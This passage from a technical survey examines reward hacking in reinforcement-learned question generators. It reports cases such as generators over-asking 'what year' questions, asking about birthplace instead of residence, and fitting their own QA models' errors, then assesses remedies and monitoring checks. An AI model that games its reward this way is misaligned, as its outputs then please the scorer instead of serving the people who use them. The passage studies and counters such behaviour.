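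The benefit was small in any case. On the CoQA dataset, a QA model that received the original question and the conversation had an F1 of 84.5. Questions from a rewriter trained only on human rewrites lowered this to 80.6, and training the rewriter on the reward raised it to 84.7. On another dataset, QuAC, the figures were 67.8, 62.9 and 67.6. Much of the gain from the reward may therefore have come from undoing harm that the rewriting caused.

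Ishii and colleagues also constrained the generator with a KL penalty and made it copy the first one to three tokens of the original question during training. Without the copying, F1 on CoQA was only 81.1.

### Event extraction and the QA model's preferences

Event extraction is the task of finding who or what played each role in an event, such as the attacker in a battle. Hong and Liu (2024), in *Towards Better Question Generation in QA-based Event Extraction*, trained a generator to write a question for each role, which a QA model then answers. They combined two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The larger one is the overlap between the QA model's answer a′ and the correct answer a, counted in words:

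$$\frac{|a \cap a'|}{\max(|a|,\,|a'|)}$$

The smaller one measures how well another model can recover the meaning of the original passage from the question. This favours questions that include details of the event. The researchers used the combined score to choose pairs of good and bad questions, trained a reward model on them, and then trained the generator on the reward model's scores.

After this training, the generator's questions led to exactly the right answer 41.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. The figure was 39.9% without the score for the QA model's answer and 40.2% without the score for recovering the passage. Both scores therefore contributed, though the differences are small.

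In one passage, the banker Callum McCarthy is about to start "one of the most important jobs in London's financial world", and Howard Davies is stepping down. The generator asked "Who was hired as one of the most important jobs?" The wording is wrong, since a person is not hired "as a job", but the QA model correctly answered McCarthy. The earlier version had asked "Who was hired by banker?", and the QA model wrongly answered Davies.

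The successful question repeats a phrase from the part of the sentence about McCarthy, so the QA model could have found him by word matching. Hosking and Riedel's generator similarly wrote "who in anglicans?" by copying a word next to the answer. However, Hong and Liu also tried their generator's questions on GPT-4, which had not supplied the reward, and the questions still worked better than templates or questions from the untrained version. Their generator had therefore not just adapted to one QA model's quirks.

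### Asking about the wrong city

*Towards Collaborative Question Answering* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case of a dataset correlation affecting a generator. It uses an artificial world of people, companies and cities, and three QA models, each of which answers questions about one of these groups. The QA models are almost perfect. A generator receives a question that none of them can answer alone and has to send them simpler questions, picked from a list of templates.

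For example, the question might be which company is the largest in the city where a certain person lives. The generator should ask which city the person lives in, then ask for the largest company in that city. It gets a reward of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The more successful version of the experiment also deducts a small amount for each step at which no QA model, or more than one, has an answer.

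In this world, almost 99% of people live in the city where they were born. When the generator should have asked where a person lives, it almost always asked where they were born. The final answer was right for 80.1% of test questions, but the generator asked the right series of sub-questions for only 52.6%. So for at least 27.5% of test questions, the answer was right even though the sub-questions were wrong.

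The QA models answered between 99.6% and 100% of simple questions correctly, so their mistakes can't explain this. The correlation was in the data that determined the final answers. Asking about the birthplace leads to a wrong answer only for the roughly 1% of people who have moved. This lowers the average reward by about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1, so the generator had almost nothing to gain from learning the difference.

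Hu and colleagues then changed the share of people who live where they were born. As this share rose, the generator's accuracy on the sub-questions eventually dropped sharply, while the final answers stayed about as accurate. This is the only experiment in this group in which researchers varied a correlation in the data and observed the generator's output change with it. The frame filling in the Summary Loop is an example of a generator gaming a score, while the concerns about invented memories and padded captions are mostly about what a reward would allow.

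The researchers also trained three sets of QA models on the same data from different random starting points, and trained one generator with each set. Every generator did 0.9 to 7.7 percentage points worse when paired with a set it had not trained with, although all the sets were about equally accurate. Each generator had apparently adapted to the errors of its own QA models.

The reward in this study gave the two sub-questions almost the same score, whereas the confidence reward probably scored year questions higher than others. The year questions are therefore an example of a generator exploiting a score, but the role of the dataset remains a hypothesis.

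## Remedies that have been tried

Researchers have tried changing the QA model, the reward computed from it, and the training on that reward. Fixing the target answer in advance and giving the reward less weight may have protected earlier question generators from learning shortcuts. Most tests of the other remedies measured accuracy or variety rather than the share of questions about years, so judging whether they would have helped Xie and colleagues requires some inference.

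### Debiasing with a model that sees only the shortcut

One can make a QA model rely less on a shortcut by first training a second model that can use only that shortcut. If this limited model answers a training question correctly, the question is a poor example for teaching reading comprehension, and the main model should learn less from it. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) used four limited models. The table shows how many training questions each one answered correctly.

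| What the limited model receives | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passage and the question word | 17.9% | 26.8% | 47.5% |
| The passage without the question | 8.8% | 18.2% | 38.5% |
| The question and the sentence most similar to it | 51.9% | 56.5% | 51.0% |
| Everything, but with a very simple network | 32.7% | 45.1% | 38.7% |
| Questions that all four got right | 3.4% | 6.9% | 23.2% |

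On HotpotQA, a model given only the question word answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. Almost a fifth could be answered without seeing the question, so the question word added about nine percentage points.

The method then has four steps:

1. For each training question, each limited model gets a weight. This is the probability it gave to the right answer, or zero if its top choice was wrong.
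2. The researchers multiply the weight by 1 minus the ratio of the limited model's accuracy to a normal QA model's accuracy. Otherwise, a shortcut that solves most of a dataset would cancel most of the training.
3. They take the smallest of the four weights, F.
4. A new QA model learns to copy the normal model's probabilities, but learns less from questions with a high F.

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of the last step. One multiplies the question's training loss by 1 − F. The other flattens the probabilities that the new model has to copy:

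$$p'_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-F}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-F}}$$

Here p_j is the normal model's probability for word j of the passage. Flattening is more relevant to a confidence reward because it lowers confidence directly. Suppose the normal model gives "1891" a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest evenly among the other eight words of the sentence about Marie Curie. With F = 0.3, the new model's target for "1891" is about 0.81. If the new model matches this target for both the start and the end of the answer, the reward falls from 3.00 to about 1.65.

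When Wu and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, flattening raised the share of exactly right answers from 63.7% to 65.0% on that dataset, and from 34.0% to 36.4% on average across six datasets not used in training. It made almost no difference with NewsQA, where the limited models rarely succeeded.

This method would need changes to handle year questions. The first limited model receives only the question word, which for "in what year" is presumably "what", so it can't detect that the question is about a date. F is also the smallest of the four weights, so it is zero unless all four limited models are right, which happens for only 6.9% of HotpotQA's questions. One could use the question-word model alone. On Natural Questions, flattening with only that model lowered accuracy on the dataset itself by about 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, but raised the average on the other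 six datasets by about 1.6 points.

### How much of the shortcut remains

A QA model can score higher on new datasets while still using a shortcut, because the new datasets may allow the same one. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) therefore measured reliance on shortcuts directly. They split SQuAD's validation questions into two groups by a feature such as answer length, and compared a model's accuracy on the two. To allow for chance, they counted only the gap between the confidence intervals. They also measured the gap for human annotators, since one group may be harder.

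One of their seven features counts the names in the passage that are of the type the question asks for, such as personal names for a "who" question. This is nearly a count of candidate answers. However, they split the passages into those with no such name and those with at least one, so the result does not show how a model behaves with one candidate rather than several.

The researchers tested three remedies on BERT. Resampling repeats questions from the smaller group until both groups are equally common in training. Learned mixing trains the QA model jointly with a limited model, so the QA model gains little from learning what the limited model has already learned. Confidence regularisation is the flattening method for a single shortcut. The table shows the change in F1 on datasets that the models had not trained on.

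| Method | Average over six features | Aimed at the number of matching names: AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | −0.45 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Learned mixing | −5.31 | −0.1 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | +2.33 | −1.0 | +5.9 | +2.0 |

Only resampling reduced the gap for every feature. Learned mixing reduced it most on average, but often made the model less accurate on SQuAD. Confidence regularisation did best on the new datasets, but sometimes increased reliance on the shortcut it was meant to remove. When the researchers used it to reduce the model's preference for answers close to words from the question, average F1 on the new datasets rose by 2.8 points, but the gap widened by 1.1 points. The gains that Wu and colleagues report could likewise be real even if their models did not rely less on the question word.

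Removing one shortcut also tended to strengthen others, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. Training took longer, too. Ordinary training converged within 10,000 steps, while confidence regularisation needed 20,000 to 30,000 and learned mixing 60,000 to 100,000. (Elsewhere in the paper, the slowdown is about fourfold for the former and 3.5-fold for the latter.)

Using a larger model helped more reliably. The gap was 1.2 points smaller on average for the large version of RoBERTa than for the base version. Changing the training data also helped. A model trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a QA model, relied less than the SQuAD model on every feature where the gap exceeded the human one. However, Mikula and colleagues note exceptions to the benefit of more pretraining, including the number of matching names. They speculate that more pretraining can make it easier for a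 model to treat question answering as a search for names.

Debiasing could probably narrow the reward gap between questions about years and other questions, but it gives the QA model no information about whether a question can be answered.

### Training on questions without answers

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that a paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Type matching fails on such questions because the paragraph always contains a span of the right type.

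A QA model trained on these data can assign probability to "no answer" as well as to the words of the passage. If it gives "no answer" a probability of 0.7 for both the start and the end, "1891" gets a confidence of at most 0.3, even when it is the only year in the passage. The confidence reward is then at most 0.36, below the baseline of 0.69, so training would make the question about radium less likely.

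The best early model reached an F1 of 66.3 on this task, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that never answers. The same model had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When the models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the plausible wrong answer about half the time.

According to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading* (2023), later models surpassed people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but still struggled with those that arise naturally, as when someone searches for a fact that the retrieved page lacks. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an analysis that found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect. A high score on these questions is therefore not enough to show that a QA model can judge a generator's questions well.

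Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, ran a test close to the problem with year questions. They trained a large BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, then gave it single sentences and asked when or where an event in the sentence took place. In one group of unanswerable questions, the sentence contained a time or place of the right type, but it belonged to something else. For example, a woman "went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", and the question asks where she lost her seat. In another group, the sentence contained no time or place of the right type. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions the model correctly declined to answer, and its F1 on answerable ones.

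| Training data | Unanswerable, candidate present | Unanswerable, no candidate | Answerable (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 20.8% | 28.5% | 62.4 |
| MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 | 46.4% | 75.6% | 71.7 |
| MNLI without the "neutral" label, then SQuAD 2.0 | 26.0% | 47.2% | 78.1 |

After training on SQuAD 2.0 alone, the model answered 79% of the unanswerable questions that had a candidate answer. It had declined 78% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, so its ability to decline barely transferred to short, simple sentences about events. The passages that Xie and colleagues used were also short.

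MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Training on MNLI first helped a great deal, particularly when the data distinguished "left open" from the other cases, which roughly matches the distinction between unanswerable and answerable questions. But the model still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions whose passage contained a candidate answer. A generator trained on such a model's confidence could learn to ask more of these questions. Sulem and colleagues do not give separate results for times and places, and they measured whether the model answered, not how confident it was.

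The transfer might be better if the unanswerable training questions resembled the generator's mistakes. Xie and colleagues did this for their relevance classifier by swapping names in human questions, and the classifier worked well as a reward. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that such automatic edits produce easy examples. Their best model scored 89.6 on a dataset with edited questions and 67.6 on the validation questions of SQuAD 2.0. Edited questions are therefore a poor test of a model, but they may still be useful for training a reward, since the generator also makes crude mistakes, such as asking what year a book was born.

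Newer language models have not eliminated the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, and its subtitle states that reasoning models fail at this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not act on it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses this kind of information to classify new questions, by finding a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with unanswerable ones. That signal could replace confidence in a reward, although a generator might learn to exploit it too. Stronger models have appeared since these three papers.

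### Subtracting a second QA score

One remedy is to subtract a second score that has the same flaw as the QA model, rather than repair the model. *Ask to Learn* does this by defining the reward as the QA model's confidence given the surrounding context minus its confidence given the sentence alone.

The table shows the average of each term, in percent. Two of the SQuAD generators had extra training on ordinary question generation first. The QuAC figures are for questions written by always choosing the most probable next word.

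| Generator | Confidence, context | Confidence, sentence | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, before reward training | 52.1 | 57.9 | −5.7 |
| SQuAD, after | 56.0 | 55.9 | +0.1 |
| SQuAD with extra training, before | 50.8 | 63.1 | −12.3 |
| SQuAD with extra training, after | 56.4 | 58.5 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD, human questions | 74.9 | 54.1 | +20.8 |
| QuAC, before | 48.3 | 48.9 | −0.5 |
| QuAC, after | 55.4 | 57.5 | −2.2 |

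Training was supposed to raise the difference. On SQuAD, the difference rose but stayed far below that of human questions. On QuAC, it fell, and it also fell with the two other ways of choosing words that Scialom and Staiano tried. The human ratings on SQuAD hardly changed, with or without the extra training. With it, relevance rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and soundness fell from 3.13 to 3.06, on a scale of 1 to 5.

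The results for variety are mixed. Scialom and Staiano conclude that the reward made questions more diverse, but their measure of similarity among the generated questions rose from 72.6 to 76.5 without the extra training and fell only from 81.6 to 80.5 with it.

This subtraction was not designed to remove a preference for dates. A better control for that purpose might be the QA model's confidence when it receives the passage and only the words that reveal the answer type:

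$$r = c(\text{full question}) - c(\text{"in what year?"})$$

where c is the QA model's confidence. For the sentence about Marie Curie, the second term would be close to 1, because 1891 is the only year. The question about radium would then earn almost nothing. Unlike the empty-summary score in the Summary Loop, which cancels out of the training, this control depends on what the generator writes, so it does change what the generator learns. The trouble is that the sound question "In what year did Marie Curie move to Paris?" would also earn almost nothing. The control removes the incentive to ask about a lone year but can't separate good year questions from bad ones.

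### Comparing a question only with others of its type

Another way to remove the advantage is to score year questions against other year questions, and "who" questions against other "who" questions. Xie and colleagues compared every question's reward with the same constant. One could instead subtract the average reward for the question's answer type, measured on the starting generator's questions.

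The numbers here are a calculation, not a test. Using the earlier rough estimate, suppose year questions score 0.62 more than others on average. Subtracting each type's average removes this gap, but the share of year questions can still grow, because training with a KL penalty responds to the average of exp(r/β), which is sensitive to extreme rewards. If the rewards within each type follow a normal distribution, the odds of a year question change by a factor of

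$$\exp\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{year}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{other}}^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a type. With standard deviations of 0.8 for year questions and 0.4 for others, and β = 0.5, the factor is about 2.6. The share would rise from 11.2% to about 25%. Dividing by each type's standard deviation as well would remove this effect.

Scoring within types keeps the mix of questions roughly constant but does little to improve their quality. Among year questions, an unanswerable question about radium, paired with a passage that contains only one year, would still outscore an answerable question paired with a passage that contains two. The generator could also exploit the categories. If "when" and "what year" counted as separate types, for example, it could raise its reward by moving its worst questions into the type with the lower average.

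A more general approach is to train the scoring model so that an irrelevant feature doesn't affect its scores, as Durmus and colleagues did for copying in their classifier for faithful summaries. The equivalent for questions would be an answerability classifier from which one can't predict the answer type. Year questions would need to be answerable as often as other questions in the training examples, because otherwise removing the bias would also remove real information.

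### Matching the reward instead of maximising it

Training a generator to maximise its reward pushes it towards producing only the highest-reward question. Ren and colleagues instead train it to produce each question with a probability proportional to its reward. If one question has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the generator should still produce the second, but half as often as the first.

Their generator receives a passage x and a target answer a. It first writes a statement d that contains the answer, such as "Tesla died at the age of 86", and then turns it into a question q. A separate model scores the statement by the probability that the passage implies it. The question's reward is

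$$r_q = p(q \mid x)^{1/|q|}\; p(a \mid q, x)^{1/|a|}$$

where |q| and |a| are the numbers of tokens. The first factor measures fluency, and the second is an answer-match reward. Training minimises

$$\left[\log \pi(q, d \mid x, a) - \log \frac{r_d\, r_q}{Z(x, a)}\right]^2$$

Here π is the generator's probability for the statement and question together, r_d is the statement's reward, and Z is another network's estimate of the total reward of all possible outputs. The loss is zero when every output's probability is proportional to its reward. The training examples come from the generator, a version of it with altered randomness, and a store of earlier high-reward outputs.

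Ren and colleagues compared this with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and with PPO, using the same two-step generator for all three. They measured similarity as the average BLEU score between five questions for the same passage and answer, so a lower score means more variety. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the questions were answerable.

| Training | Similarity, SQuAD | Similarity, NewsQA | Answerable, SQuAD | Answerable, NewsQA |
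| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human questions only | 49.9 | 39.7 | – | – |
| REINFORCE | 67.8 | 63.6 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 56.9 | 55.4 | 84.0% | 90.3% |
| Proportional matching | 55.3 | 49.2 | 86.4% | 91.6% |

Every kind of reward training reduced the variety of questions, and proportional matching reduced it least. But proportional matching did not clearly make questions more answerable. REINFORCE did better on answerability on one split of SQuAD, and the differences on a second split and on NewsQA were small.

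GPT-3.5 also answered the REINFORCE questions correctly most often. The human evaluation found that these questions stayed very close to the wording of the passage, which may explain the result. Ren and colleagues take this closeness as a possible sign of over-optimisation. Earlier generators with a fixed target answer drifted in a similar way.

Proportional matching should weaken the preference for years in a generator that can choose what to ask about. For example, if a year question has a confidence of 0.95 and an equally common question about a person has a confidence of 0.50, proportional matching with confidence as the reward makes the year question 1.9 times as likely as the other. With the logarithmic reward and a KL penalty, the year question becomes 10 times as likely at β = 1 and 100 times as likely at β = 0.5.

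A weakness of proportional matching is that its ideal distribution depends only on the reward, not on what the starting generator wrote. Under a KL penalty, a bad type of question that was very rare at first stays rare for a while. Proportional matching gives each question a probability proportional to its reward, so a bad type with decent rewards and many possible wordings can take up a large share of the output. In practice, the initial training on human questions and the fluency factor should limit this. The method also relies on the reward to judge the relative quality of questions correctly, so it reduces the damage from a biased QA model without correcting the bias.

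### Using the score without training on it

Another remedy is to use the score only to select questions, not to train the generator. In reranking, the generator writes several questions about a passage and only the one with the highest score is kept. Filtering discards every question that scores below a threshold. Neither method can teach the generator new shortcuts, and one can replace a faulty score without retraining the generator.

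The mix of questions can still change a lot. Suppose 11.2% of the generator's questions ask "what year", independently of one another, and a year question always gets the highest score. If the program keeps the best of n questions, the share of year questions among those it keeps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.112)^n$$

With five questions per passage, this is 44.8%, almost exactly the share that Xie and colleagues found after training. With 16, it is 85%. Both figures assume the worst case, in which year questions always score highest. Even so, reranking with a biased score can cause as large a shift as training on it. Shapira and colleagues saw agreement with users' false beliefs grow in the same way when they kept the highest-scoring of many responses.

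A filter multiplies the odds of a year question by the ratio of the pass rate for year questions to the pass rate for other questions. If 60% of year questions and 20% of other questions pass, the odds triple and the share of year questions rises from 11.2% to about 27%. For that share to reach 45.0%, year questions would have to pass 6.5 times as often as others.

Reranking allows a simple safeguard, which is to set how many questions of each type to keep and then pick the highest-scoring ones within each type. This fixes the mix exactly, but a biased score could still rank the worst questions about years above better ones.

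Damastuti, Gumelar and Firmansyah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Supervised LLM Question Generation from Educational Textbooks*, tested a filter that does not use a QA model. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 wrote 566 questions with answers from Indonesian primary school textbooks. The main measure was whether the answer appeared in the book. A small network, trained with rewards to accept or reject questions, rejected 26 of 170 test questions, and the answers to the other 144 were all in the book. At that rate, getting 100 accepted questions would require generating about 118.

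A simple rule that searches the book for the answer got exactly the same result as the network, unsurprisingly, since one of the network's six inputs already recorded whether the answer was in the book. Stricter instructions also achieved most of the benefit without a filter. The answer was in the book for 97.9% of questions when the prompt set strict rules and 72.8% when it set loose ones.

Checking whether the answer appears in the text is a much weaker test than checking whether the question can be answered. The question about radium would pass if the generator gave 1891 as its answer. The filter also rejected a sensible problem in which a boy has 3 pens and finds 5 more. It would also change the mix of questions, because the answer was in the book for 94.2% of factual questions but only 70.2% of story problems. If factual questions, reasoning questions and story problems were equally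 common at first, filtering would reduce the share of story problems from a third to about 28%.

### Checks before and during training

No remedy removes the bias completely, so it makes sense to check for it. Xie and colleagues recommend testing before training whether the reward agrees with human ratings. A random sample can miss a rare type of question that the reward greatly overrates, but having people rate the questions with the highest rewards largely solves this. In the earlier example with 0.5% unanswerable year questions, one could generate 10,000 questions, score them all and have people rate only the top 50, which would all be unanswerable year questions.

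Comparing question types also requires rating enough questions of each type. A random sample of 200 from the starting generator contains only about 22 year questions. If two thirds of these are answerable, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points, too large to detect a moderate difference from other types. With 100 questions of each type, it falls to about 5 points.

During training, the cheapest check is to count question types, which needs no raters. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

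$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1 - p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1 - p_2)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of questions counted from each generator. Xie and colleagues do not report the counts behind their shares of 11.2% and 45.0%. With 200 questions from each generator, the standard error would be 4.2 percentage points, so the rise of 33.8 points would be about eight times as large. Even 50 questions from each would have been enough to notice it. A count of 200 would also detect a doubling to 22.4%, at about three standard errors, long before the share reached 45.0%. This calculation covers chance in the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs.

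The count should cover every common opening phrase and answer type, because nobody knows beforehand which will become more frequent. The generator should also choose words by the same method before and after training, because a change of method alone could look like a reward problem. For example, "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" made up 4.18% of the training questions for Scialom and Staiano's QuAC generator. When the generator kept several of the most probable word sequences at each step, about 80% of its questions began with "are", even without training on a reward.

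Counting reveals a change in the mix of questions, but not whether the reward distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Testing that requires matched pairs like those proposed earlier for the sentence about Marie Curie. SQuAD 2.0 is not ideal, because its unanswerable questions have no matching answerable ones. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points this out and makes each of its unanswerable puzzles by deleting a single example from a solvable puzzle. One could test a QA-based reward similarly, by deleting the sentence that contains the answer and checking whether the reward falls. The remaining text should contain another span of the same type as the answer, or the test will be too easy.

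The result can be summarised as the share of pairs in which the answerable version gets the higher reward, where 50% is chance. The test needs both versions for the same reason that AbstentionBench includes answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that a model could otherwise score well by declining everything. Similarly, a reward that is low for every question would look good if the test used only unanswerable versions. The share should be calculated separately for years, people and places, because a reward could do well overall and still be close to chance on questions about years.
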